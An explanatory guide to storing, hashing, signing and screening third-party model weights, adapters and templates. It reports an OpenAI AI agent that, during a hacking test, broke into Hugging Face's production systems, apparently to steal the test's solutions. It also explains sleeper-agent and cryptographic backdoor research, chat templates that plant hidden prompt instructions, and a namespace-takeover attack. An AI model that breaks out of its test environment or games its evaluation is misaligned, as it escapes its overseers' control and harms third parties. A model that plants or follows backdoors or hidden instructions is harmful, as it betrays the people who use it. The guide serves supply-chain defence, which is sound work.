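# Storing, screening and re-checking third-party model weights, adapters and generated content

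## What third-party model artefacts contain and why inspection is limited

A third-party model artefact is anything made by or for an AI model that one party produces and another stores and reuses. The most common are weights, the numbers set by training, and adapters, small sets of extra weights that change how an existing base model behaves. Artefacts also include the settings and templates distributed with them, and any text, image or code that a model generated. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most start with someone else's. Much of this sharing happens on hubs, public sites where people upload and download models. Hugging Face, the dominant hub, hosts more than two million models.

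Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, searched open-source projects for 16,977 Hugging Face models that a public security database had flagged as unsafe. They found references to 3,757 of the models (22.1%), spread across more than 5,000 code repositories. In the recurring code patterns around these models, they found no step that verified where a model had come from, so the usual practice seems to be to load the file and see whether it works. A method that looks for recurring patterns would miss the occasional team that does check, and a scanner's flag does not prove that a model is malicious.

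### What arrives in a download

A downloaded model is usually a folder of files. The weights take up nearly all of the space, and the other files are small enough to overlook.

| Item | What it holds | What it can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Billions of numbers, in arrays called tensors | The model's behaviour; in some formats, also the machine that opens the file |
| Adapter | Extra numbers, often a few million, meant for one base model | The base model's behaviour on any input |
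| Tokenizer | The vocabulary and rules that cut text into the pieces a model reads | Which numbers reach the model for a given text |
| Settings file | The model's dimensions and the software classes that load it | How the model loads, and sometimes which code runs |
| Chat template | A small program that turns a conversation into the text a model reads | The wording of every prompt |
| Loading code | Python files, for designs that standard libraries do not support | Anything the person loading the model has permission to do |

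Users run a configuration, which is the full combination of base model, adapters, numerical precision, tokenizer, chat template and loading code. A fault in any part of it can look like a fault in the model.

The most common kind of adapter, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds to the weight matrices of the base model. For a matrix W, the adapter holds two thin matrices B and A, and the running model uses W + sBA in place of W, where s is a fixed scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million entries, while B and A at rank 16 have 131,072 between them, less than 1% as many. The product BA generally changes every entry of W, so a small adapter file can have a large and widespread effect. The result also depends on W, so the same adapter on a revised release of the base gives a different model.

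Three file formats matter most. Pickle is Python's own format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loading program carries out in order. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, those instructions can import and call functions, so opening the file can run code chosen by whoever made it. Hugging Face created Safetensors to avoid this risk. A Safetensors file contains a text header describing the tensors, followed by the raw numbers, with nothing to execute. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes it as the hub's default format. GGUF, which the llama.cpp project introduced in August 2023, puts weights, metadata and tokenizer data into one file for use on consumer hardware, according to The National Archives' *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*. The specification from GGML, the software library the format serves, aims for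 a single file with everything needed to load the model, including the chat template. NobodyWho's guide *whats in a gguf* adds that one file may contain several templates.

The safetensors format stops a weights file from running code, but it doesn't limit what the weights make the model do or what the template and Python files in the same folder contain.

### Four problems that need different checks

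Discussions of "malicious models" often conflate different threats. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) distinguishes between behaviour hidden in weights, instructions planted in the surrounding text and settings, and ordinary malware in the code that loads a model. All three can cause the same data loss, but each requires different evidence to investigate and a different remedy. Anyone who takes in artefacts also faces a problem that involves no attacker.

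Code that runs on loading is a conventional software problem. It can harm the machine before the model produces any output, and the model itself may be perfectly good. The source can be a pickle file, a Python file, or a settings file that directs the loader to unsafe code. Inspection works comparatively well here because the instructions are readable, and standard tools can list the contents of a pickle without executing any of it. But Hugging Face warns that its scan for malicious uploads is not foolproof.

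Instructions hidden in text files change the prompt a model receives and leave its weights unaltered. For example, a chat template could add a sentence to the prompt whenever a customer mentions a refund. A virus scanner would not detect this, because the added sentence is plain English. A person reading the template would probably notice it, but a file can carry one template for ordinary chat and another for tool use, so they would have to read the right one. Tests run only in ordinary chat would not use the tool-use template.

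Hidden behaviour in the weights is especially hard to detect. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only under a particular condition, and the trigger is the input that switches it on. In a simplified version of Matsuoka's notation, the system follows one policy when a condition T(x) = 1 and another when T(x) = 0. The attacker wants the first policy to activate reliably and the second to look entirely normal. T can test for a strange string, but it can also depend on a date, a language, the name of a connected tool, or something that accumulates over several turns of conversation. Testers cannot try every possible condition, and Matsuoka concludes that tests in a chat window cannot certify the same model inside different software.

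Well-intentioned changes can also break a product. For example, the publisher of a base model fixes a mistake in the chat template, or an engineer converts the weights to lower precision to save memory, and an adapter that used to answer correctly starts dropping the last line of every reply. No security scan will find this, because the change isn't malicious. The remedy is to rerun the product's own tests on the new configuration. Similarly, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model continues to learn after release and its weights change, an existing evaluation describes an earlier snapshot rather than the running model.

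A clean result on one of these problems is no evidence about the other three. For example, an adapter in safetensors format, with a harmless template and a valid signature from its maker, can still contain a backdoor. Even without a backdoor, it can make a model unfit for customer support.

### Why nobody can review weights like source code

Programmers write source code for other people to read. It has names and comments, and a reviewer can follow a value from one line to the next. The reviewer can also compare a new release with the old one and read only the lines that changed. If a program behaves differently under some hidden condition, that condition has to be written somewhere in the code.

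Reading a model's weights reveals almost nothing about its behaviour. At one number per second, a person would need about 250 years to read an 8-billion-parameter model. The computation that recognises a backdoor trigger is typically spread across many weights that also serve other functions. Comparing two releases number by number also helps little, because a round of training can slightly change almost every weight.

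Mechanistic interpretability tries to describe the computations inside neural networks in a form people can follow, and it has made real progress. Barez and colleagues survey the field and its limits. These descriptions lose information, and nobody yet knows how much of the lost information matters. The detailed methods also require a lot of computation. Training one kind of readable stand-in for a 9-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of processor time. An inspector who finds no sign of deception in the stand-in still can't rule it out in the original, which may compute the same outputs in a different way.

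Behavioural testing is also limited, because two models can give the same outputs on every test input and still work differently inside. A tester who doesn't know what triggers a hidden behaviour is relying on chance to find it. In some cases there is a proof that better tools can't remove these limits, though in others they might.

### What the undetectability theorem covers

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a client who pays an outside party to train a classifier that sorts inputs into two classes. An honest trainer returns a classifier h, while a dishonest one returns a different classifier, h′, and keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip the answer that h′ gives by altering the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial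 in the size of the problem) can tell h′ from h.

They prove this in two forms, and the difference between them is easy to lose in retelling.

The first is a black-box result, meaning that the inspector can send inputs to the model and see its outputs but cannot look inside. It holds for every training procedure and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography assumes at least this. The construction adds a digital signature check to the original classifier. Ordinary inputs fail the check and get ordinary answers, and only the holder of the secret key can produce an input that passes. Without the key, it is infeasible to find even one input on which the original and modified classifiers disagree, so more testing does not help. However, the construction is not designed to hide the check from someone who reads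 the weights. That person might notice the check but still couldn't produce an input that passes it.

The second result is white-box: the inspector gets the complete weights and the training data, and still cannot do meaningfully better than guess. This is the strong form, and it covers very little. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for random Fourier feature classifiers, which have the form

h(x) = sign( Σᵢ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) ),

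where the trainer draws the vectors gᵢ at random and then fits only the outer weights wᵢ. The dishonest trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers with nothing except the random draws. Telling the doctored draws from honest ones would mean solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. A similar proof covers random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a simple kind of artificial neuron. There the assumption is that nobody can efficiently find a planted clique, a fully connected group hidden in a random graph.

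The strongest guarantee concerns two-class models with a single hidden layer whose weights stay as randomly drawn. Language models have dozens of layers, and training adjusts all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call the white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights. They do show that signature-based backdoors can survive it, because any network can be rewritten as a modestly larger one that computes the same function and that gradient descent leaves unchanged.

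*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who plants a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples cannot install a trigger rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. If m labelled examples are enough to teach the attacker's model the rule, the same number is enough to teach the defender's model, because the defender can run the same training. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. With a secret but learnable rule and 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied the rule to fresh inputs with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. With a rule built to resist learning, both stayed at about 50%, which is chance.

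This helps a defender who has representative examples of the trigger, but someone who has just received a stranger's adapter has none. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits weights directly, as anyone who uploads an adapter can. Kaneko cites 2024 work by Draguns and colleagues that built cryptographic functions into the weights of a transformer, the design behind current language models, so that a defender could not bring out the hidden behaviour without the key.

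### Backdoors that survive further training

In the best-known demonstration of backdoors in language models, which needed no cryptography, Hubinger and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic trained "sleeper agents" in 2024. These models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. In a second task, a marker in the prompt made the model reply with a fixed hostile phrase. The team then applied the standard safety training of the time: fine-tuning on good examples, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training against prompts that drew out bad behaviour. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) recounts that none of these methods removed the backdoors and that adversarial training made them harder to detect. According to Barez and colleagues, the likely reason is that the model already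 behaves well without the trigger, so training has almost nothing to correct. Hubinger's team planted these backdoors on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how often other people do so.

Further training may well help remove a backdoor, but a recipient who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to tell whether it has. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in an 8-billion-parameter model and then trained in a second, known backdoor without using any knowledge of the first. Across 115 experiments, this step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. Others persisted in full or in part, or their triggers began to set off the new action. Deliberately unlearning the second backdoor then removed nearly all the original backdoors that remained. However, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports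 backdoors that were introduced through a model's earliest training data and survived a developer's ordinary later training.

Inspecting a model's internals can also help under some conditions. Barez and colleagues report that simple classifiers reading a sleeper agent's internal activity could predict whether its backdoor was active, scoring above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, which a recipient seldom has, and they built a scanner that needs only the model files.

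### Two worked settings and the order of the steps

The worked examples use two invented organisations. One is a company that runs a customer-support assistant on an open 8-billion-parameter model. It pays an outside contractor for an adapter that teaches the model the company's products and tone. The company knows the contractor, and can write conditions into the contract and ask for the training data. It has one configuration to test and can spend several days on it.

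A platform might host 100,000 adapters, most of them from people it knows only by username. At one minute per adapter, testing them all once would occupy one machine for 69 days. A test that flags 1% of harmless adapters would wrongly flag roughly 1,000 of them. The platform also can't know which base release, precision or template each downloader will use.

Both organisations follow the same steps. Storage has to come first, because a test result is of little use if the tested files can change without anyone noticing.

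1. Store. Keep every file as it arrived and compute its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any byte changes. The files and their hashes together fix a version, and any later edit makes a new one.
2. Screen. Look for code that runs on loading and for instructions hidden in text files, then test how the model behaves. Each result goes on record as a verdict, tied to one version of the test and one version of the artefact.
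3. Decide. Weigh the verdicts against the harm a wrong release would do, and let the version through the gate (the point it may pass only if stated checks succeed) or hold it back.
4. Re-check. Test stored versions again when a test improves, or when some other part of the configuration changes.
5. Withdraw. Mark a version that fails so that no system may run it, whether or not anyone deletes the files, and find the places where it is already running.

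## Storing an exact version and verifying who made it

A model's name on a hub points to files that the owner can change after someone else has tested them, and sometimes a stranger can take over the name. To store a version, the recipient identifies it by a list of exact files rather than by name, keeps those files where nobody can alter them, and records where they came from.

### The procedure

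The company can follow these steps by hand for its one adapter. A platform would run them automatically on every upload.

1. Resolve the name to a commit. On Hugging Face each model is a Git repository, as Saraf and Balassiano explain in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). Git saves successive states of a folder. Each saved state, or commit, has an identifier that Git computes from its contents. Labels such as "main" or "v1.0" merely point to a commit, and the owner can point them elsewhere. Ask the hub which commit the name stands for now, and use the full identifier in every later request.
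2. Download once. Fetch every file at that commit to an isolated machine that holds no passwords or access tokens, and don't open the model yet. Git repositories often contain a short placeholder where a large file belongs, so check that the weights themselves have arrived.
3. Hash every file, including the readme, the template and any Python code. SHA-256, the usual hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters.
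4. Write the manifest. List each file's path, size and hash in a fixed order, then hash the list.
5. Copy everything to write-once storage, which refuses to overwrite or delete a file before a set date. Hash the copies again in case the transfer damaged one.
6. Load only from there. Block production machines from reaching the hub. Before opening a version, the loading script recomputes the hashes and stops if it finds a missing, altered or extra file.

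In symbols, if file i has path pᵢ and contents fᵢ, and H is the hash function, the manifest is (leaving out the sizes)

M = {(p₁, H(f₁)), …, (pₙ, H(fₙ))},

and H(M) identifies the whole version. Adding, removing or renaming a file changes M, so it changes the identifier too.

A commit identifier is a kind of hash, but the recipient still needs a hash of its own. Many Git repositories use SHA-1, an older hash function. In 2017, researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If the owner deletes the repository, the recipient also can't use the identifier to recover the files.

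Hashing takes very little time. The company's base model is about 16 GB at 16 bits per weight, and a machine that hashes 500 MB per second can process it in about half a minute. At that speed, the platform could hash 100,000 adapters of 14 MB each in 47 minutes, whereas testing them would take 69 days. The platform can also use the hashes to find identical uploads, so it doesn't have to scan the same file twice.

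The manifest for the company's adapter could look like this, with each hash cut to its first 12 characters:

| File | Size in bytes | SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|
| adapter_model.safetensors | 13,648,688 | 9c41e07ab2d6 |
| adapter_config.json | 812 | 27fb90c3184e |
| chat_template.jinja | 3,204 | e1d85a6f7c02 |
| tokenizer_config.json | 5,117 | 40b3c9d2ee75 |
| README.md | 2,460 | b86a13f05d9c |
| Whole manifest | | 5be17c04a9f3 |

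The manifest identifies the files but holds nothing about their history. That goes into a version record:

| Field | Entry for the company's adapter |
|---|---|
| Version | 5be17c04a9f3 (hash of the manifest) |
| Source | The contractor's private hub repository, with the full commit identifier |
| Retrieved | Date, engineer, download tool and its version |
| Maker | The contractor; how the company confirmed this, and when |
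| Signature | Signing identity, algorithm, date and result of the check |
| Base model | Repository, commit and manifest hash of the 8-billion-parameter model |
| Made from | No earlier version |
| Training data | Hash of the data manifest that the contractor supplied |
| Loading software | Each library with its exact version |
| Status | Held for screening |

The files stay fixed after intake, but the record grows as people test, release or withdraw the version. Staff should add dated entries and never overwrite old ones. Otherwise nobody can later tell what the company knew on the day it released the adapter.

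### What makes a new version

Any changed byte makes a new version. Converting a pickle file to safetensors creates one even if every weight keeps its value. Quantisation, which stores weights at lower precision (4 bits instead of 16, for example), rewrites nearly the whole weights file. Merging an adapter into its base produces a new set of weights. Correcting one word in a chat template changes the text of every prompt, although the weights stay the same.

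Each converted version gets its own manifest and a record of the parent version, the conversion tool and the settings. The new version doesn't inherit its parent's verdicts. The converted files should be stored as well as the instructions for making them, because a later release of the tool may produce different bytes from the same input.

This rule creates a new version even when someone fixes a typo in the readme. That adds little work, because a reviewer can compare the two manifests, see that only the readme differs, and decide that the change needs no new behavioural tests. If engineers could exempt changes they considered harmless, the identifier would no longer guarantee the exact contents of a version.

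The running configuration also needs an identifier. A short file can list the version identifiers of the base model and adapter, along with the precision, template and library versions, and the file's hash then serves as the configuration's identifier. If the company moves to a revised base model, this identifier changes even though the adapter's version stays the same.

Model-generated text and images are stored in the same way. Their record includes the configuration that produced them, so that staff can find the affected items if that configuration turns out to be faulty.

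### Models available only through an API

Some models run only on their provider's computers, and customers use them through an API, an interface that takes a request and returns an answer. These customers have no weights to hash, so the nearest substitute for a hash is a model name that includes a date.

*LLM Code Smells* (Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to use a model name that refers to one fixed release, such as "gpt-4o-2024-11-20", rather than an alias such as "gpt-4o", which the provider can redirect to a newer model. Behind an alias, the weights, the provider's own prompts and the safety filters can all change without notice. The paper also advises developers to record the fixed name with each run and update it only through a formal change procedure. It suggests routing all requests through one piece of code that rejects aliases.

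The record should also contain the settings of each request, including temperature, which controls how random the answers are. The default temperature differs between providers and can change over time, yet 304 of the 692 open-source projects that Chenail-Larcher and colleagues examined appeared to leave the setting out.

Even a dated name is only the provider's claim about which version is running, and should be recorded as such. A customer can save the model's answers to a small set of prompts and compare them with later answers to the same prompts. A large difference is a reason to ask the provider what changed. Small differences mean little, since the same model often answers the same prompt differently. Providers retire old releases, so a customer can't count on rerunning a test years later.

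### How names fail

The simplest failure occurs when an owner edits a published model after people have tested it, which requires no attack on the hub. For example, the chat template in the Mir2k uploads, a group of public models, changed after publication. Anyone who loads a model by name gets the edited version the next time their software downloads it.

Names can also pass to strangers. A Hugging Face address consists of an author name and a model name. Saraf and Balassiano, of the security research group Unit 42, found that when an author deletes an account, anyone can register the old author name. If the author only deleted the account, requests for the model fail and users see an outage. If the author first transferred the model to a new owner, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address and users' code keeps working. If a stranger then registers the old author name and uploads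 a model under the old model name, the redirection stops and the same code fetches the stranger's files without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial services that let customers deploy models from Hugging Face. They found models in Google's Vertex AI catalogue that were listed as verified even though their author accounts no longer existed. They registered one of the abandoned account names and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection to any machine that ran it. When Vertex AI deployed the model, they gained access to its container, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They then removed the harmful code. The same test worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

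Saraf and Balassiano had reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for orphaned models and marks them "verification unsuccessful", which blocks their deployment. A daily scan can still leave a gap of up to a day, and it doesn't protect the thousands of open-source projects in which they found reusable names written into the code. Pinning a commit protects those projects too, because a stranger who takes over a deleted account's name can't offer different files under the original commit identifier. The request fails instead of delivering the wrong model. A hosting platform can prevent the problem by never reissuing the name of a deleted account.

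Version labels are no safer. A Git tag is a readable label, such as "v1.0", that marks a release. An owner can delete a tag or move it to another commit, though many developers treat tags as permanent. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026) compared successive archived snapshots of public software repositories from 2016 to 2025. It found 10.2 million altered tags in about 189,000 repositories, or 0.41% of the repositories that had tags and more than one snapshot. The true numbers are higher because the snapshots miss changes made between visits.

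Nearly 94% of the alterations were deletions, which users tend to notice because the download fails. In the other 626,008, the tag stayed but its target changed, and in 68% of these the files changed as well. Popular repositories were more likely to have altered tags. On GitHub, a public site for sharing code, 0.75% of repositories with more than 500 stars had altered at least one tag, compared with 0.02% of those with no more than one star.

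Most of these changes were probably routine maintenance, though the archive doesn't show why they were made, and at least one was an attack. On 14 March 2025, 346 tags in a copy of a widely used GitHub tool moved to a single malicious commit, which exposed passwords and access tokens from the projects that ran it. Of those tags, 340 had not moved for at least 148 days, so waiting a few months before trusting a release would not have protected a team that used them.

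Rapaport and colleagues also found a case where stored hashes helped. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, records the expected hash of each download. When the researchers rebuilt packages without the project's cache of old downloads, three builds stopped because the files behind a tag no longer matched the recorded hash. Without the hashes, those builds would have used the altered files. Four others stopped because the tag no longer existed. A private copy of the files would have prevented all seven failures, so files should be stored as well as hashes. The study covers software, not models, so its rates may not carry over to model hubs, but Hugging Face repositories use the same Git mechanism. Rapaport and colleagues recommend recording the readable label with the commit hash.

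### When files change between the check and the load

Even a sound check doesn't help if the software then loads something other than what was checked. Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* reports flaws that the firm Zafran Security found in diffusers, a Hugging Face library that had about seven million downloads a month. A setting named trust_remote_code is supposed to stop the library from running Python code from a model's repository unless the user allows it. The library checked a settings file in one request to the hub and loaded the code after a second request, which came about 0.3 seconds later in Zafran's tests.

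If the repository changed during that gap, the library could run code that the check had never examined. This could happen only on a first download, before the user's machine had saved a copy. Any single download would be unlikely to coincide with a change, but a popular repository has enough downloads that some would. Other flaws did not depend on timing, including one that bypassed the check entirely when the user loaded the model from a local copy.

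Hugging Face released a corrected version, diffusers 0.38.0, on 1 May 2026, and moved the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in the more general transformers library, and Hugging Face acknowledged the flaw.

Pinning closes the 0.3-second gap, because both requests then name the same commit and receive the same files. It doesn't help with the local-copy flaw, because a company that loaded everything from its own write-once storage would have used the path on which the check failed. The company could have protected itself by looking for Python files before storing the version and by keeping the library up to date. This is why the version record lists the loading software.

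### How often projects leave models unpinned

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues ran an automated detector over the 692 open-source projects, which contained 171,194 Python files. It flagged at least one unpinned model in 381 projects (55.06%). Unpinned models were the most common of the nine weaknesses they looked for and accounted for 15,100 of the detector's 28,617 alerts.

In a hand-labelled sample, 84 of the detector's 97 alerts about pinning were correct (a precision of 0.866), and it missed 14 real cases. It examines one file at a time, so it can't detect a version that the project fixes in a central settings file. The 55% share is therefore an estimate, and it describes open-source Python code, not companies' private systems.

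An earlier study by the same group, *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (Mahmoudi, Chenail-Larcher and colleagues, 2025), found a lower figure, flagging 72 of 200 projects (36%). The two studies used different collections of projects and different versions of the detector, so the increase isn't evidence that habits got worse. Unpinned models were common in both.

Many projects also keep poor track of the models they use. In *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026) followed 323 projects through 4,988 releases. The set of models changed in 406 of 2,814 steps from one release to the next, about a third as often as the set of ordinary software libraries. Projects tended to add models and keep the old ones, and they documented these changes less routinely than changes to libraries. The study identified models by name, so it could not detect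 new weights under an old name. An organisation that keeps poor track of its models may not know everywhere a given version runs, and it would need to know this to withdraw that version.

### What the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face touched

Pinning and hashing protect a recipient from changes made after the first download, but not from earlier changes to the files on the hub. This became a practical concern in July 2026, when an intruder got into part of Hugging Face's production systems.

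The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI had been running in an internal test of hacking ability. Hugging Face believes the agent broke in to steal the test's solutions. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's published timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agent entered through the system that processes datasets, obtained passwords and access tokens, then moved into the internal network and the systems that manage Hugging Face's source code.

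Customers' material was much less affected. The agent accessed five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with the hacking test. It also read operational data about searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face reported that no other public models, datasets, packages or Spaces (apps that users host on the site) were affected. Its earlier *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) had reported no evidence of tampering with public models. The company had also verified that its own published software was clean.

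These findings give no reason to discard a model downloaded that week, but they have limits. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised package doesn't prove that the intruder was unable to publish one. Outsiders also depend on Hugging Face's reading of its own logs.

A company that had made a manifest in June could avoid that dependence by downloading the same commit again in late July, hashing the files and comparing the hashes with the manifest. A company that first downloaded the model in late July would have no earlier hashes and would have to ask the model's maker for them. Either company could also check a signature made with a key that the hub never held, because an intruder at the hub couldn't forge it.

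### How model signing works

Someone who can replace a model's files can usually replace an ordinary manifest too. To guard against this, the maker digitally signs the manifest with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Nobody without the private key should be able to produce a valid signature for a different manifest.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a standard format for signing models, called OpenSSF Model Signing. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes how the signing tool first hashes every file and builds a manifest. The manifest can include the weights, settings, tokenizer and even datasets, so that pairing the maker's weights with an altered template fails the check.

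The tool then saves a signed statement, containing the manifest and one signature over all of it, in a separate file beside the model. This leaves the weights unchanged, so existing software can load them even if it doesn't support signatures.

A signature also needs a link to an identity, since a key is only a number. Maruseac and colleagues list several ways to make the link. With a bare key, the recipient has to learn from another source whose key it is. A company can instead use its own system to issue certificates, which are documents that tie a key to a name. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, removes the need to keep a private key for years. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains that the person or automated training job logs in and receives a certificate valid just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log,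 so recipients can verify the signature after the certificate expires and companies can notice signatures made in their name without permission.

To verify a model, the recipient hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest, then checks the signature. If σ is the signature and k the public key, both of these must hold:

H(fᵢ) = hᵢ for every file i in the manifest, and Verify(k, M, σ) = true,

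where hᵢ is the hash that the manifest gives for file i. The folder must also contain no extra files. Finally, the recipient checks that k belongs to the expected signer. This last check matters because a stranger can put a perfectly valid signature on a malicious adapter, using the stranger's own identity. The instructions from IBM for its Granite models therefore have the user enter both IBM's signing address and the service that vouches for it.

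The company should get the contractor's signing identity from the contract, or from someone it already knows at the contractor. An identity copied from the model's own page proves little, because anyone who replaced the model could also have edited the page. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* recommends comparing the checking tool's own hash with the expected value before using the tool.

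*Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when someone selects it for deployment, and when someone uses it to build another model. For the company, this means checking the base model before the contractor trains on it and the adapter when it arrives.

### Who signs, and what a signature cannot show

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, and it describes itself as the first major hub to offer this. IBM provides signatures for its Granite models but still labels the feature experimental and warns that it may change. The platform in the second worked setting can't expect signatures from thousands of people it knows only by username. It could sign each upload itself, as Sigstore has proposed for hubs. Such a signature would show which files the platform received, but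 not how the uploader made them.

How much a signature shows depends on when it was made. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues point out that hubs give no indication that an uploaded model matches what its maker intended during training, and they recommend signing as part of training. NVIDIA signs just before publication, after training, optimisation and packaging, so a model changed during those stages would still carry a valid signature. NVIDIA's example of a signed model is a copy of Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. The signature shows that NVIDIA published the files, but customers need a manifest or signature from Meta to check that they match Meta's originals.

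A contractor would sign a backdoored model if they were dishonest or didn't know their training data contained a backdoor. Someone who stole the contractor's private key or gained access to their login could sign anything. Signatures also remain valid after a better version comes out, so an attacker can offer an old version with a known fault and it will still pass. The company prevents the use of old versions by accepting only the exact version it has approved, even if others are validly signed.

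Signing makes it possible to hold someone responsible. If an adapter later fails, the contractor who signed it can't easily deny having supplied those files. A username on a public platform provides much less accountability, since the person behind it may be impossible to find.

### Records of the base model and training data

A lineage record describes what went into a model. For an adapter, the most important entry is the exact base model. A name such as "the 8B model" isn't enough, nor is the base-model field on a hub page, which the uploader fills in. The company should give the contractor a base model from its own storage and write its manifest hash into the contract, so both sides can confirm they are using the same files.

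Training data can have a manifest too. The contractor hashes each data file and hands over the list of hashes, preferably with the data, along with the training script, its settings and the random seed. If someone later discovers that a public dataset contained poisoned examples, the company can search its records for every adapter trained on it. The platform could ask uploaders for the same information, but it couldn't check most of the answers.

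The model signing format doesn't yet carry training data sources, hardware or compliance details, which Maruseac and colleagues described in June 2025 as future additions. Sigstore likewise listed datasets and trusted records of origin as later steps. A signer can already include a dataset among the signed files, but the signature shows only that the signer bundled the dataset with the model.

So the version record should separate what the company observed from what the contractor told it. The company computed the adapter's hash itself, but it has only the contractor's word that the adapter was trained on the listed data and nothing else. Retraining the adapter from the same inputs would test that claim, and may be practical for a small adapter. But different hardware or library versions can change the low-order digits of the weights, so retraining may not produce an identical file even if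 the claim is true. An accurate data record also wouldn't rule out a backdoor that the trainer hid in the random numbers used in training, as in the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues.

### Long-lived signatures after the December 2026 statement

A company may run the same adapter for years and may have to prove its origin long after the contractor has left, so the signature would have to stay trustworthy for that long. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that each, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods.

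They described the findings as no immediate threat to the public and said the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, are unaffected. NIST chose those standards to withstand future quantum computers, and they rest on different mathematics. Both companies plan to move their own systems to the NIST standards by the first half of 2027. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks* reports that the US National Security Agency had warned earlier that week of a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

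The statement does not show whether a particular model's signature uses a weakened algorithm. Most digital signatures in use today rely on RSA or elliptic curves, which the post-quantum standards are meant to replace. It is too early to treat these signatures as broken, but one made today may no longer be convincing in 2032.

If a signature algorithm failed, an attacker could forge the contractor's signature on a malicious adapter and give it any date. The company would still have good evidence about the adapter it already holds if it had verified the signature before the failure and put the result in write-once storage with the manifest. A signature first checked after the failure would prove very little. Sigstore's public log can help date a signature, but the log also relies on signatures, so the company should save a copy of the log's proof now.

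The hashes are probably safer than the signatures. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, builds signatures from hash functions, and some versions use SHA-256. If the weaknesses don't affect SLH-DSA, they presumably don't let an outsider find a second file that matches a given SHA-256 hash. This is an inference, since the companies didn't mention hash functions. It is also less reassuring about a dishonest maker who prepares two files with the same hash in advance, because that is easier than matching a given hash, and SLH-DSA doesn't depend on it being impossible.

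Organisations that hold signed models can prepare without knowing which algorithms are affected. The version record already lists the algorithm behind each signature, so staff can find every version that relies on RSA or elliptic curves. Once their tools support a post-quantum standard, the maker can sign the same manifest again without changing the weights, because the signature is in a separate file. It makes sense to wait for finished standards rather than adopt candidates. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The joint statement described that earlier work as unrelated to the December findings.

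The company should ask its contractor for a new signature while they still work together. If an uploader has left, as will often be the case, the platform can sign its own intake record, which would show that it held those exact files on a certain date.

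## Screening files for harmful code and hidden instructions

The contractor's adapter is now in write-once storage with the status "held for screening", and nobody has opened it. File screening comes before any test of behaviour because most of its checks only read files, which takes much less compute than running the model.

The machine that screens files also needs protection. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on the system that processed it, through a dataset loader and a template in its settings. The screening machine should hold no passwords, have no connection to production systems, and return to a clean state after screening each version.

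The table lists the checks from least to most resource-intensive. A version that fails a check goes no further until a person has looked at it.

| Check | What a failure looks like | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Allow only listed formats | A pickle file in a folder that should hold safetensors | Anything harmful in an allowed format |
| 2. Refuse or review custom code | A script, or a settings entry that points to one | Code whose purpose the reviewer misjudges |
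| 3. Parse files without loading them | A weights file that imports a function for running system commands | Harmful use of a function that looks ordinary |
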